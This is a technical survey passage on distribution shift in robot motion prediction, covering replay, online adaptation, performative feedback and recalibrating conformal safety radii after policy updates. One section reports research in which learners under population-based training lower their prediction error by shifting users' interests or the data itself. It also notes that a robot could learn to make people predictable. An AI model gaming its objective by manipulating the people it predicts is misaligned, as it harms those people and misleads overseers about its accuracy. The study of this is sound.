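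A related method by an overlapping group, described in *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reduced forgetting by 22.7% on average. Lin and colleagues warn that a small store can hold too little data from rare situations. Suppose a company keeps a uniform sample of 1,000 clips from a million, and 100 of the million show a child running after a ball. The store will contain 0.1 such clips on average, and has about a 90% chance of containing none. Choosing clips for variety helps, but it seems safer to set a minimum number of clips by hand for situations where a mistake could kill someone.

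Both groups used INTERACTION, a dataset of traffic filmed from drones. None of the filmed drivers responded to the updated predictor, so the experiments show how well a predictor works in new places, which is exogenous shift. In endogenous shift, some forgetting is desirable. If pedestrians have learned that the car always stops, clips from before they learned this will bias the forecast towards their old behaviour.

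Choosing which old clips to replay by situation and policy would help separate those that are still useful from those that may be out of date. Clips of rare road layouts or unusual vehicles remain useful, but a clip of a pedestrian responding to a retired version of the software is useful mainly if the predictor also receives information about how the car was driving, and it becomes less useful as people adapt. *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2025) describes a way to choose old examples that would change the network in similar ways to the latest data. This makes replay less likely to hold back new learning, but two clips can have similar effects on the network and still come from different policies.

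### Adapting to a person or a place during use

Retraining takes days or weeks, while a pedestrian may be in front of the robot for a few seconds. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, let a robot adjust within an encounter without retraining. Their method, RCRA, starts from a cautious navigation policy trained among simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot. The researchers freeze its parameters $\theta_0$ and learn a correction $\Delta\theta$ among pedestrians who make way. In use, the robot drives with

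$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + \kappa_t\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\kappa_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A second network watches how each pedestrian moves and estimates the probability that they are responding to the robot. $\kappa_t$ is a weighted average of these probabilities, with most weight on people who are close and straight ahead. The robot therefore becomes cautious when someone near it seems not to be responding.

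The researchers tested the method with 20 simulated pedestrians in a 12-metre square. In some crowds every pedestrian responded to the robot, in others none did, and three crowds contained both kinds.

| Navigation policy | Collisions when nobody responds | Path length when everyone responds | Collisions, all five crowds | Path length, all five crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with people who ignore the robot | 2.8% | 16.2 m | 1.6% | 16.2 m |
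| Trained with people who respond | 40.5% | 10.7 m | 18.8% | 11.2 m |
| Trained on all five crowds | 7.8% | 13.9 m | 3.3% | 14.6 m |
| RCRA | 4.5% | 11.0 m | 4.0% | 13.5 m |

The policy that had learned to rely on cooperation collided in 40% of runs among people who did not cooperate. RCRA avoided most of those collisions. Its paths were 17% shorter than the cautious policy's, but it collided more than twice as often, and on a road the shorter paths would not justify the extra collisions.

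Santjoko and colleagues also faced an endogenous shift in their own system. The estimates change how the robot moves, which changes the situations in which it has to make estimates. They ran the current policy, labelled what it encountered, added this to the training data and retrained the estimator. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 85%. The simulator could supply the labels automatically because its data included which pedestrians were responding. On a street, someone would have to judge from a recording whether a person changed course because of the robot.

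The simulated people responded to the updated robot only within an encounter. In the one crowd whose members changed over time, each pedestrian had a 5% chance of switching at every time step, regardless of what the robot had done. The estimator's accuracy fell to 77% in that crowd. In the trials with a physical robot, the researchers told it who would respond, so nobody has yet tested the complete system among real pedestrians.

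A predictor that adapts to a place does not need to recognise individuals between encounters. *Adaptive Human Trajectory Prediction via Latent Corridors* (2023) presents a small add-on that adjusts a trained predictor to one location using little data, and tests it on simulated and recorded pedestrians. A crossing outside a school and one outside a stadium could each have their own adjustment. *T4P* (2024) continues training the predictor during use and keeps a separate memory for each road user.

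A reasonable division is to estimate reactions for each person, learn habits for each place with enough data, and share basic skills, such as predicting how people move, across the whole fleet. A local adjustment also reflects how the robot has driven there. If the cars have always crept past a school, the adjustment for that school is fitted to people who expect them to creep.

### How often to retrain, and what to change with it

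For an exogenous shift such as roadworks, the sooner the team retrains, the better. For an endogenous shift, the team first has to collect enough encounters with the current version. It needs about 3,800 independent encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33% in the share of pedestrians who step out, at the 5% significance level. A fleet might record that many encounters at busy crossings in a day, but take months to record as many with people in wheelchairs.

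A team could retrain the predictor every night to see how its forecasts are changing, but release a new version only once it has enough data on the previous release. Even then, successive releases may not converge if people respond strongly to each one.

By default, the team should change the predictor and keep the planner fixed, as Nakamura and colleagues did. If both change and more pedestrians step out, the team can't tell which change caused it. With enough vehicles, the team could run all four combinations of old and new predictor and planner to separate the effects. Waymo's combined component can't be split this way, but its engineers could still change the training data and the objective in separate releases.

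Sometimes the predictor and planner have to change together. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined several predictors with several planners and found that greater accuracy on recordings did not always improve driving. Driving also depended on whether forecasts stayed consistent from one moment to the next and whether the predictor suited the planner. Some predictors with up to 86% fewer parameters produced driving as good as the full versions did, or better. If engineers had tuned a planner to brake late because the old predictor often wrongly expected people to step out, the same planner would brake too late with an accurate predictor. Engineers also have to recalculate the safety radius whenever they change the predictor or the planner.

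A planner that learns from experience needs simulated people to practise with, and a team might fit these to its latest logs. The most realistic simulated people do not always train the best planner. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a policy trained with one standard model of highway drivers earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested with that same model. Policies trained with each of five other models earned more in the same test.

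Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that a car practising only with recordings can learn to wait for a merging gap that the recording is certain to provide. They trained a model of the car's own path on the consequences of its driving, among both recorded vehicles and simulated ones that reacted. Collisions fell by up to 27% on nuScenes and 79.5% at dense intersections, but these tests used recorded vehicles, which did not respond to the improved car.

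### Situations the robot stops encountering

Suppose a predictor wrongly forecasts that oncoming drivers at one junction never leave room for a left turn, and after an update the car takes another route. New logs contain no left turns there, so they provide no data to correct the forecast. The update may look like an improvement even though the predictor has learned nothing. Suppose 5% of encounters took place at that junction, and the predictor was wrong in 40% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate was then 6.75%, and it falls to 5% once the car avoids the junction.

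Past precautions can hide a danger in a similar way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical case in which a model predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so relaxing their treatment because of the prediction would have harmed them. A car that has always slowed down outside a school will have few near misses there. If the predictor ignores the car's speed, it could learn that children rarely get in the car's way, and the planner might then make the car go faster.

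In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a general trade-off between changing the world with a model and learning about the world from the results. In their worst case, the people in the sample confirm the predictions while the wider population contradicts them. For a robot company, the sample could be the districts where its cars already drive. Residents there may have learned to behave as the predictor forecasts, so it could fit the company's logs very well and still fail in the next district. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their results with data on job training, so the size of the effect for robots remains unknown.

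A team can catch missing data by counting encounters in each situation for every release and investigating any count that drops sharply. It should keep the older logs of that situation, labelled with the policy the robot was running, and collect new ones on a test track or with a human driver. Until the team has the new logs, the planner should treat forecasts for that situation as uncertain, however accurate the predictor is elsewhere.

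### Caution that produces its own evidence

Even when a cautious robot stays in a situation, its caution can also keep it from collecting the data that would show the caution is unnecessary. Suppose a car's predictor forecasts that drivers in dense traffic won't make room for it to merge, so the car waits for a large gap. The drivers see it waiting and carry on. After a thousand such encounters, the logs contain a thousand drivers who did not make room, and retraining makes the predictor more confident. Even a predictor that conditions on the car's actions would have no data on what happens when the car tries to merge.

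The regret metric would miss this error because it compares the robot's decision with alternatives while holding the other drivers' recorded movements fixed, as log replay does. Given that a driver carried on, waiting was the best decision, so the regret is zero. The driver might have made room if the car had signalled and edged over, but the recording can't show this because the car did neither. A high-regret archive will therefore contain many cases of misplaced confidence and few of misplaced caution.

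A cautious car can also make its own forecasts about pedestrians come true, if people learn to step out because it stops. To test whether the caution is needed, a team can have the car signal or creep forward slightly earlier in a randomly chosen tenth of encounters, within limits that are safe whatever people do. The team should track both forecast accuracy and how long the car and the people around it wait.

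### Mistaking outside changes for the robot's influence

Suppose the share of pedestrians who step out rises from 30% to 40% in the week after a release, and that week is also the first of the school term. If the school term caused the rise but the team blames the release, it may withdraw a harmless update or correct the forecast for a feedback effect that doesn't exist. If the release caused the rise but the team blames the school term, it will retrain the predictor to expect 40% and set off another round of the feedback loop.

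Methods that detect unfamiliar data can't by themselves identify why the data is unfamiliar. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) take a movement that a network has already seen and have the network forecast the second half from the first. They use the size of the correction the network would need as a score for how unfamiliar the situation is. Engineers can use this score to choose which logs to inspect or to raise an alarm, but it doesn't distinguish changes in behaviour from changes in surroundings, because it responds to both.

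Releasing the update to some districts before others gives better evidence. If the share also rose from 30 to 38 in similar districts that kept the old software, outside causes probably account for eight of the ten points and the release for two. Behaviour around human-driven cars is a second check, though people's new habits can carry over into either comparison. When the checks disagree, the team could leave the software unchanged for a few weeks. If behaviour keeps changing, the latest release can't be the whole explanation, though people may still be adapting to it.

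### When predictable people improve the score

A predictor can reduce its error by making the outcome easier to forecast, as in the earlier example of the biased coin. Krueger and colleagues study when a learning algorithm will start to exploit shifts that it causes in its own data, which they call auto-induced distributional shift (the same thing as endogenous shift). An incentive to do so may exist but stay hidden, because the algorithm gets no feedback on the later benefits of its present choices.

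Their simplest test has two random numbers to predict, both with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying at the next step. Forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next one, where $\sigma^2$ is the first number's usual variance. If $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, the distorted forecast lowers the total error over time. An algorithm that minimises only the current error should still forecast zero.

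Under ordinary training, the learners ignored the opportunity to lower their error by changing the data. Population-based training runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and slightly alters the copies' settings. When it was added, the learners often made the distorted forecast, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The error measure was the same, but the selection step kept whichever learners had the lowest error, including those that had lowered it by changing the data.

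Krueger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 runs, population-based training gave more accurate predictions sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify this influence, but not how large it is on real websites.

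A robot company could create the same selection step unintentionally. Suppose it tries several versions of its software on the road for a month each and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error. One version drives so assertively that nearly every pedestrian waits, and its forecasts are wrong 2% of the time. Another gives way more often, pedestrians respond in more varied ways, and its forecasts are wrong 10% of the time. The company would keep the assertive version. *Kairos* includes a similar preference, since its training favours outcomes that match the robot's forecasts. Its examples mostly concern failures and unsafe contact, but among people the same preference could favour actions that get a predictable response.

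Krueger and colleagues' experiments involved no robots, and none of the robot studies discussed here shows a robot making people more predictable because of a hidden incentive. The closest example is SILI, which explicitly rewarded simulated robots for keeping their partners' strategies stable. The cars that learned to slow drivers down also did what their designers had rewarded. These experiments make it plausible that a robot could learn to make people more predictable, but they don't show that ordinary retraining has ever led one to do so.

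One proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it has made. It worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. A company could rotate its software versions between districts, although pedestrians who meet all of them would carry their habits from one version to the next. A simpler remedy would be to stop choosing versions by their live prediction error. A team can compare candidate predictors on the same logged encounters, where they can't influence anyone, and judge the complete policy by collisions, delays and how long it makes other people wait.

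## Keeping safety margins valid when people react to a new policy

Whichever predictor the team releases, some of its forecasts will be wrong, so the planner has to add an extra distance, called the safety radius, around each predicted path. As in the first section's example, changing the radius also changes how far people stray from their predicted paths. Two research groups proposed ways to handle this in November 2025 but have tested them only in simulation.

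### Setting a radius from past errors

For each past encounter, the team measures the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. Suppose that nine encounters gave errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 metres, and the team wants a radius that will contain the pedestrian's whole path in 80% of encounters. With $K$ past errors and an allowed failure rate of $\epsilon$, conformal prediction sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position

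$$k = \lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 8, so the radius is 0.9 metres.

If a tenth encounter comes from the same process as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is no larger than 0.9 metres. The argument also works for an inaccurate predictor, but the radius is larger.

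A team needs at least 19 encounters for 95% coverage and 9,999 for 99.99%. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the only valid radius is infinite.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine encounters the team might have collected. One set in ten would give a radius that covers less than about 63% of future encounters. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guard against an unlucky set by choosing a larger error. With 1,000 encounters, they take the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, which makes them at least 95% confident that the true coverage reaches their 90% target.

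Coverage is also an average over people. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the radius covers only half of their encounters, overall coverage can still be 90%. A team that wants to protect a particular group needs enough encounters with that group to calibrate a separate radius.

### Why the guarantee fails after an update

The argument about places in the list works only if old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the car collected the nine encounters above while using a cautious radius of 2 metres. With the new radius of 0.9 metres, it drives past people faster and closer. If each person now strays 0.3 metres further from the predicted path, that radius covers only five of the nine.

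Recalculating the radius from the new errors gives 1.2 metres, but also changes the car's driving again.

An outdated radius can also be too large. If the car collected its data while driving too close to people, it may have recorded many of them swerving suddenly. Once the car keeps its distance, people walk more predictably, and a radius based on the earlier swerves makes the car needlessly slow.

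### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, respond by calibrating repeatedly. The robot starts without a safety radius. After each round of encounters, the team calculates the radius $q_j$ that would have given the chosen coverage in that round, and moves the radius in use, $r_j$, most of the way towards it:

$$r_{j+1} = (1-\gamma)\,r_j + \gamma\,q_j$$

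If $\gamma$ is 0.8, $r_j$ is zero and the errors require a radius of 1 metre, the next radius is 0.8 metres. This smoothing limits how much the robot's driving changes in one round. The process ends when the radius has almost stopped changing.

The convergence proof uses two constants. $L_{MPC}$ limits how far people's behaviour can shift when the radius changes, and $L_{CP}$ limits how far the calculated radius can change when behaviour shifts. (MPC stands for model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.) If

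$$L_{MPC}\cdot L_{CP} < 1$$

then unsmoothed recalibration approaches a single stable radius, by the same contraction argument as for retraining.

Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be much larger if a few people behave very differently from the rest. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres in 91% of encounters and 3 metres in the other 9%, where the person turns back. The radius for 90% coverage is 0.5 metres. If people start turning back in another 2% of encounters, the average error rises by only 5 centimetres, but the radius increases to 3 metres.

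### One-off calibration can err in both directions

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that start around a circle and cross it, mostly towards the opposite side. Each vehicle predicts where the others will be over the next second and steers to avoid them. Only one vehicle used a safety radius in the two-vehicle tests, while all of them did in the three-vehicle tests.

The researchers compared four methods. The first used no radius, and the second calibrated once, on 1,000 encounters. The third recalibrated after every 250 encounters for four rounds, and the fourth also retrained the predictor each time. In the tables, misdetection is the share of predictions in which a vehicle's true position fell outside the predicted region, or 100% minus coverage. Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

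With two vehicles, the allowed misdetection rate was 15%:

| Method | Collisions | Deviation from path, robot | Deviation from path, other vehicle | Misdetection | Average time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius | 43.0% | 0.12 | 0.12 | – | 6.10 s | 57.0% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.3% | 7.64 s | 90.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 12.35% | 6.67 s | 96.5% |
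| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 4.1% | 6.83 s | 97.0% |

With three vehicles, it was 10%:

| Method | Collisions | Deviation from path, robot | Deviation from path, other vehicles | Misdetection | Average time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius | 35.17% | 0.17 | 0.23 | – | 8.72 s | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 2.33% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 40.4% | 11.04 s | 88.5% |
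| Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 1.04 | 1.25 | 11.03% | 13.29 s | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 0.0% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 7.1% | 11.90 s | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the robot far too cautious. Its regions missed only 0.3% of positions, and it failed to reach its goal in time in 9.5% of runs, sometimes because of a deadlock. With three vehicles, the same procedure made the robot far too lax, and its regions missed 40.4% of positions. A team therefore can't correct an outdated radius just by adding a fixed amount.

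The deviations may explain why the error changed direction. When one of two vehicles began to keep its distance, the other strayed less from its path (0.08 instead of 0.12), so it probably became easier to predict. When all three kept their distance, they had to make larger detours, which an existing predictor may not have accounted for.

A low collision rate doesn't show that a radius has the coverage its designers chose, because a vehicle can leave its predicted region without hitting anything and the others keep replanning. In the three-vehicle test, a 40.4% misdetection rate led to collisions in only 2.33% of cases.

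Repeated calibration clearly helped with two vehicles, but with three, recalibration alone ended slightly above the 10% allowance and succeeded no more often than calibrating once. The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6% is the relative increase from an 88.5% success rate to 97%, and the version that reached 97% also retrained the predictor.

The robot also has to drive during the intermediate rounds. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the misdetection rate rose from 0.2% in the first round with a radius to 16.6% in the second, and the collision rate rose from zero to 6.5% before falling to 0.5% by the fourth. A company that followed this procedure on a street would expose people to the second round's higher collision risk.

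Reaching the stopping rule also doesn't prove that the radius has settled. With three vehicles and no retraining, the radius met the rule after about four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit kept going, it began to change again. They concluded that the stable point was unstable. The swings were largest with the least smoothing. If the product of the two constants had been below 1, the radius should have returned to the stable point after small disturbances, so the condition probably did not hold in this test. Binny and Dixit don't report an estimate of $L_{MPC}$ that would let readers check this.

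### Allowing for people's reactions before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (November 2025, since revised) aim for coverage after every policy update. Before each update, they calculate how far the change in policy could move people and add that distance to the radius.

Let $\pi_j$ be the robot's policy in round $j$, and $y_t(\pi_j)$ the position at time $t$ of a person who meets it. The researchers assume a limit on how strongly each person's next movement depends on where they are, where the robot is and what it does. From this they derive a constant $\beta_T$ such that

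$$\max_t \lVert y_t(\pi_{j+1}) - y_t(\pi_j)\rVert \le \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

The left side is the furthest a person could end up from where they would have been under the old policy, given the same intentions. The right side is $\beta_T$ times the largest change in the robot's controls. Since nobody moves further than this, no prediction error can grow by more than this. The bound applies to every individual, so it covers even a small group that reacts strongly, which could be missed in the example of people turning back.

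The new radius is difficult to calculate because it depends on the new policy, which the planner can't choose until it has a radius. The researchers add a second constant, $L_U$, which limits how much the controls change for each metre of change in the radius. Multiplying the two gives $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$, the furthest that people could move for each metre of change in the radius. It is then enough that

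$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1} - r_j\rvert$$

where $q_j$ again comes from the errors in the latest round. The smallest radius that satisfies this is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j \end{cases}$$

Suppose that $\kappa$ is 0.2, the car has been using a radius of 2.0 metres, and the radius calculated from the latest errors is only 1.0 metre. The rule gives a new radius of $(1.0 + 0.4)/1.2$, or 1.17 metres. Shrinking the radius by 0.83 metres could move people by up to 0.17 metres, and the extra 0.17 metres covers that movement.

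If the car has been using a radius of 1.0 metre but needs 1.5 to cover the errors, the rule gives $(1.5 - 0.2)/0.8$, or 1.63 metres. The radius has to grow by more than the 0.5-metre shortfall because people may also react to the increase. The rule requires $\kappa$ to be below 1 because otherwise each extra metre of radius could add at least another metre of error, and no increase would be guaranteed to cover the shortfall.

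The team can avoid using $L_U$ if the planner tries different radii until it finds one that covers the latest errors plus the effect of the actual change in controls. This takes more computation, and in the car–pedestrian simulation it led to the same final radius.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The method must start with a radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the robot might use. In a narrow street, a radius that large may leave the car no way forward, and the guarantee applies only if the planner can find a plan that respects the radius.

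$\beta_T$ can also become too large to be useful, because small differences in someone's path build up over time. If each step of a simulation can magnify an existing difference by 5%, a constant disturbance adds up to about 13 times its size after 10 steps and 209 times after 50. The researchers acknowledge that their formula can be overly conservative even over moderate periods, and propose estimating the constants from data gathered with a range of radii. For a car, though, some of those radii would be small and not yet shown to be safe, so the team would need a test track or a simulator.

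Like the theory of retraining, the method assumes that people and the planner respond smoothly to small changes. If a slightly larger radius makes the planner pass someone on the left instead of the right, the controls change abruptly and $L_U$ may not exist. The paper derives $L_U$ under conditions that exclude such jumps, but ordinary obstacle avoidance often involves choosing which side to pass on.

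The confidence level applies to each round separately. With 95% confidence per round and independent data, the chance that at least one of 20 rounds falls short of its coverage target could be as high as 64%. A team that updates often should therefore use a higher confidence level in each round, which requires more data.

The method keeps the predictor fixed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that it could allow for updates to the predictor with small changes, but they leave this extension out. A team that retrained the predictor could recalculate past errors with the new version, using logs kept out of training, but would still have to limit how much the resulting policy change could alter people's behaviour.

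### Results with a pedestrian and with drones

In the car–pedestrian simulation, a pedestrian walks in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second but moves away from the car as the car gets closer. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. The car must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian during the five-second encounter. The researchers ran 1,000 encounters per round and aimed for 90% coverage.

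Their method started with a large radius, reduced it over several rounds and settled near 0.78 metres. Coverage stayed at the target throughout. When they instead set each radius from the latest errors, without allowing for the effect of the update, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. The cautious car had barely disturbed the pedestrian, so the errors were small and the radius shrank too far. Coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing.

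Two other methods kept using errors from the start of the experiment, or from a pedestrian who did not react. They ended with radii near 0.54 metres and almost no coverage. The car reached its goal more efficiently with these radii, so a team that looked only at driving performance might have preferred them.

This simulation may understate the danger because its pedestrian always moves away from the car, which puts many of the errors in a safe direction. A real person may freeze in front of the car or turn back into its path.

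In the second test, one drone flew among five others, with 200 runs per round. Based on the first errors, the required radius was about 1.31 metres. With $\kappa$ set to 0.6 and a starting radius of 8 metres, the rule gave 3.82 metres for the next round, and the radius was near 1 metre by the fifth round. The drone made more progress towards its goal while coverage stayed above 90%.

The drone experiment is weak evidence that the extra allowance matters, because all the methods tested avoided every collision. The other drones had trained together to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour when the radius changed.

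The paper's convergence proof also doesn't cover a $\kappa$ of 0.6. Coverage after each update requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, but the proof that the radius settles requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3. In the worst case, which occurs only when the radius grows, an update multiplies the distance from the stable radius by $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. This factor is 0.5 when $\kappa$ is 0.2 and 3 when $\kappa$ is 0.6. When the radius shrinks, a step in the proof gives the smaller factor $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.75 when $\kappa$ is 0.6. The drone's radius started high and came down, which may explain why it settled.

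Engineers can justify such constants more easily for robots they control than for the public. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses the same idea of adding an allowance before each update to give each class of robot in a team its own margin. Robots on one mission affect each other, so the paper combines their errors into one score per class for each mission, instead of treating every robot as a separate data point. A robotaxi company has a similar problem if one commuter supplies 30 of its 1,000 encounters, because those 30 are not independent.

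### People who learn between updates

The most serious limit of both November 2025 methods is that they assume the way people react to the robot's behaviour stays fixed. In each simulation, other road users respond to what the robot does now, and if the old policy returned, they would respond to it as they did before. Neither guarantee covers people who learn from one round to the next.

In the example where the radius shrank to 1.17 metres, the extra 0.17 metres allows for people's immediate reactions to the update. Over the following month, people may also learn that the car now passes closer, and begin to hurry or turn back more often. If this adds another 0.3 metres to the prediction errors, the radius may need to be 1.47 metres, even though the software hasn't changed since the update.

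One could extend the rule by adding an allowance $a$ for learning:

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + a + \kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1}-r_j\rvert$$

With $a = 0.3$, the radius would shrink from 2.0 metres only to 1.42. However, $a$ is hard to estimate. The team could keep the software fixed for several weeks and measure how much the errors grow, but this would show how people learn about the old policy, and they may learn something different about the new one. Updating more often would give people less time to learn between rounds, but would also give the team less data for each calibration. A change of season between rounds also undermines the calculation, which assumes that only the policy has changed.

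Even with fixed reactions, guaranteeing coverage at a stable point takes much more data when feedback is strong. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) define sensitivity, $L$, as how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes. They prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly as $1/(1-L)^2$. A team therefore needs about four times as much data as it would without feedback if $L$ is 0.5, and about 100 times as much if $L$ is 0.9.

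If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative predictions in every possible environment. Suppose the share of pedestrians who step out is either always slightly above the forecast or always slightly below it. The data would look almost the same in both cases, so a team with limited data couldn't tell which it faces, but repeated retraining would end with nearly everyone stepping out in the first case and nearly nobody in the second. This is a worst case, and a particular street may be much easier. Mahrous and Di Pietro's experiments include simulated credit scoring but no robots. Their $L$ is also on a different scale from $\kappa$, so a team can't substitute one for the other.

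### Other ways to set the margin

Teams have several alternatives, which differ in what they guarantee and in whether the guarantee still holds when people react or learn.

| Method | What it guarantees | If people react to an update | If people learn between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off conformal prediction | Chosen coverage for encounters like the past ones | Fails | Fails |
| Repeated calibration | Chosen coverage once the radius has settled | Holds if it settles | Fails |
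| Calibration with an allowance for each update | Chosen coverage after every update | Holds if the bound is correct | Fails |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Chosen coverage on average over time | Holds on average | Holds on average |
| Robust conformal prediction | Chosen coverage for any shift up to a given size | Holds if the shift is small enough | Holds if the shift is small enough |
| Worst-case reachability | No collision if people stay within physical limits | Holds | Holds |

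Adaptive methods adjust the margin while the robot operates. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes the version by Gibbs and Candès as continually re-estimating a single parameter. A simple rule of this kind would widen the radius by 9 centimetres whenever someone leaves the predicted region, and narrow it by 1 centimetre whenever they stay inside. Over a long period, the widening and narrowing must roughly balance, so people leave the region in about one encounter in ten. This works even if people are learning, because the rule doesn't assume that future encounters resemble past ones.

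But the average can hide long dangerous periods. If a car's regions contain everyone on nine quiet streets and nobody at one busy crossing, its coverage is 90% when each place has the same number of encounters. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object to adaptive methods for this reason in *When Environments Shift*. The simple rule also finds how small the radius can be by reducing it until someone leaves the region.

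A team that knows how its policy will change can instead reweight old data in advance. If the old policy passed pedestrians quickly in 10% of encounters and the new one will do so in 50%, each old encounter with a quick pass counts five times as much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts reweighting in advance with methods that react to a shift afterwards, and itself starts from a policy already known to be safe. Reweighting handles reactions to manoeuvres already in the logs, but not new manoeuvres or new habits. The weights also become hard to calculate when a policy involves many continuous choices.

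Robust conformal prediction increases the radius enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size, whatever its cause. The guarantee fails if that size is too small, but too large a size makes the robot overcautious. Rahaman and colleagues use conditions the robot can observe, such as traffic density, to reduce the shift they must allow for. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for the current conditions, and the method adds an allowance for the model's inaccuracy.

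They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents, whose sideways movement varied across ten settings. They trained the generative model on five of these settings. A safety radius calculated from a single set of old data often led to collisions when the robot planned its whole route at the start. Using artificial errors without the extra allowance also led to some collisions. The two versions with the allowance kept coverage at the 90% target and had almost no collisions in any setting. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for all the methods, even when coverage was poor.

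With 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, each planning step took less than half a second, which the researchers consider fast enough. But their simulation runs in steps of an eighth of a second, and a car at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in half a second. The researchers leave shifts caused by people's response to the robot for future work. The size of those shifts would depend on the next policy, which brings back the original circular problem.

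Learning the safety margin with a neural network doesn't avoid this problem either. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains a network to adjust the margin as the robot moves among others. The paper reports that the robot did not exactly meet its 99% safety target, and that the method would perform worse if behaviour in deployment differed from the training data.

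Worst-case reachability needs no data on what people usually do. The planner works out everywhere a person could physically get to and avoids all of it. The safety guarantee holds whether people react, learn or deliberately try to obstruct the robot, as long as the assumed limits on their speed and acceleration are correct. But the regions to avoid grow quickly. Someone who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 15 metres after five seconds. In the car–pedestrian encounters, which also lasted five seconds, a radius of 0.78 metres was enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reject worst-case planning as too conservative, and the most cautious planner in the SLIDE experiments was also the slowest.

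A car could plan for the worst case over a shorter period. If it is travelling at 5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in one second, after 2.5 metres. A running pedestrian covers 3 metres in that time. The planner could use a conformal radius to choose an ordinary path, and accept the path only if the car could always stop before reaching anywhere the pedestrian might be. An error in coverage would then usually cause an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. But pedestrians would have good reason to believe that the car will stop, and Millard-Ball expected them to exploit this.

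## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Even with a valid safety margin, a company has to decide whether a new policy is fit to release. Suppose its robot car joins a motorway by signalling and waiting for a three-second gap. A new version starts to move over at a two-second gap, predicting that the driver behind will slow down. Before release, the company can test this version on recordings, in simulation and with people in a driving simulator. It can then release the new version in stages and monitor how drivers respond.

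### Accuracy on recordings

The cheapest test is to run the predictor on recorded traffic and compare its forecasts with what people did. The usual measure is average displacement error, the average distance between predicted and actual positions:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the actual one. This shows how well the predictor forecasts ordinary traffic, but the old version's recordings contain few merges into two-second gaps. Suppose the new predictor's error is 5% lower in 99% of recordings, and twice as high in the 1% that resemble the new merges. If the old predictor was equally accurate in both, the overall error still falls by about 4%.

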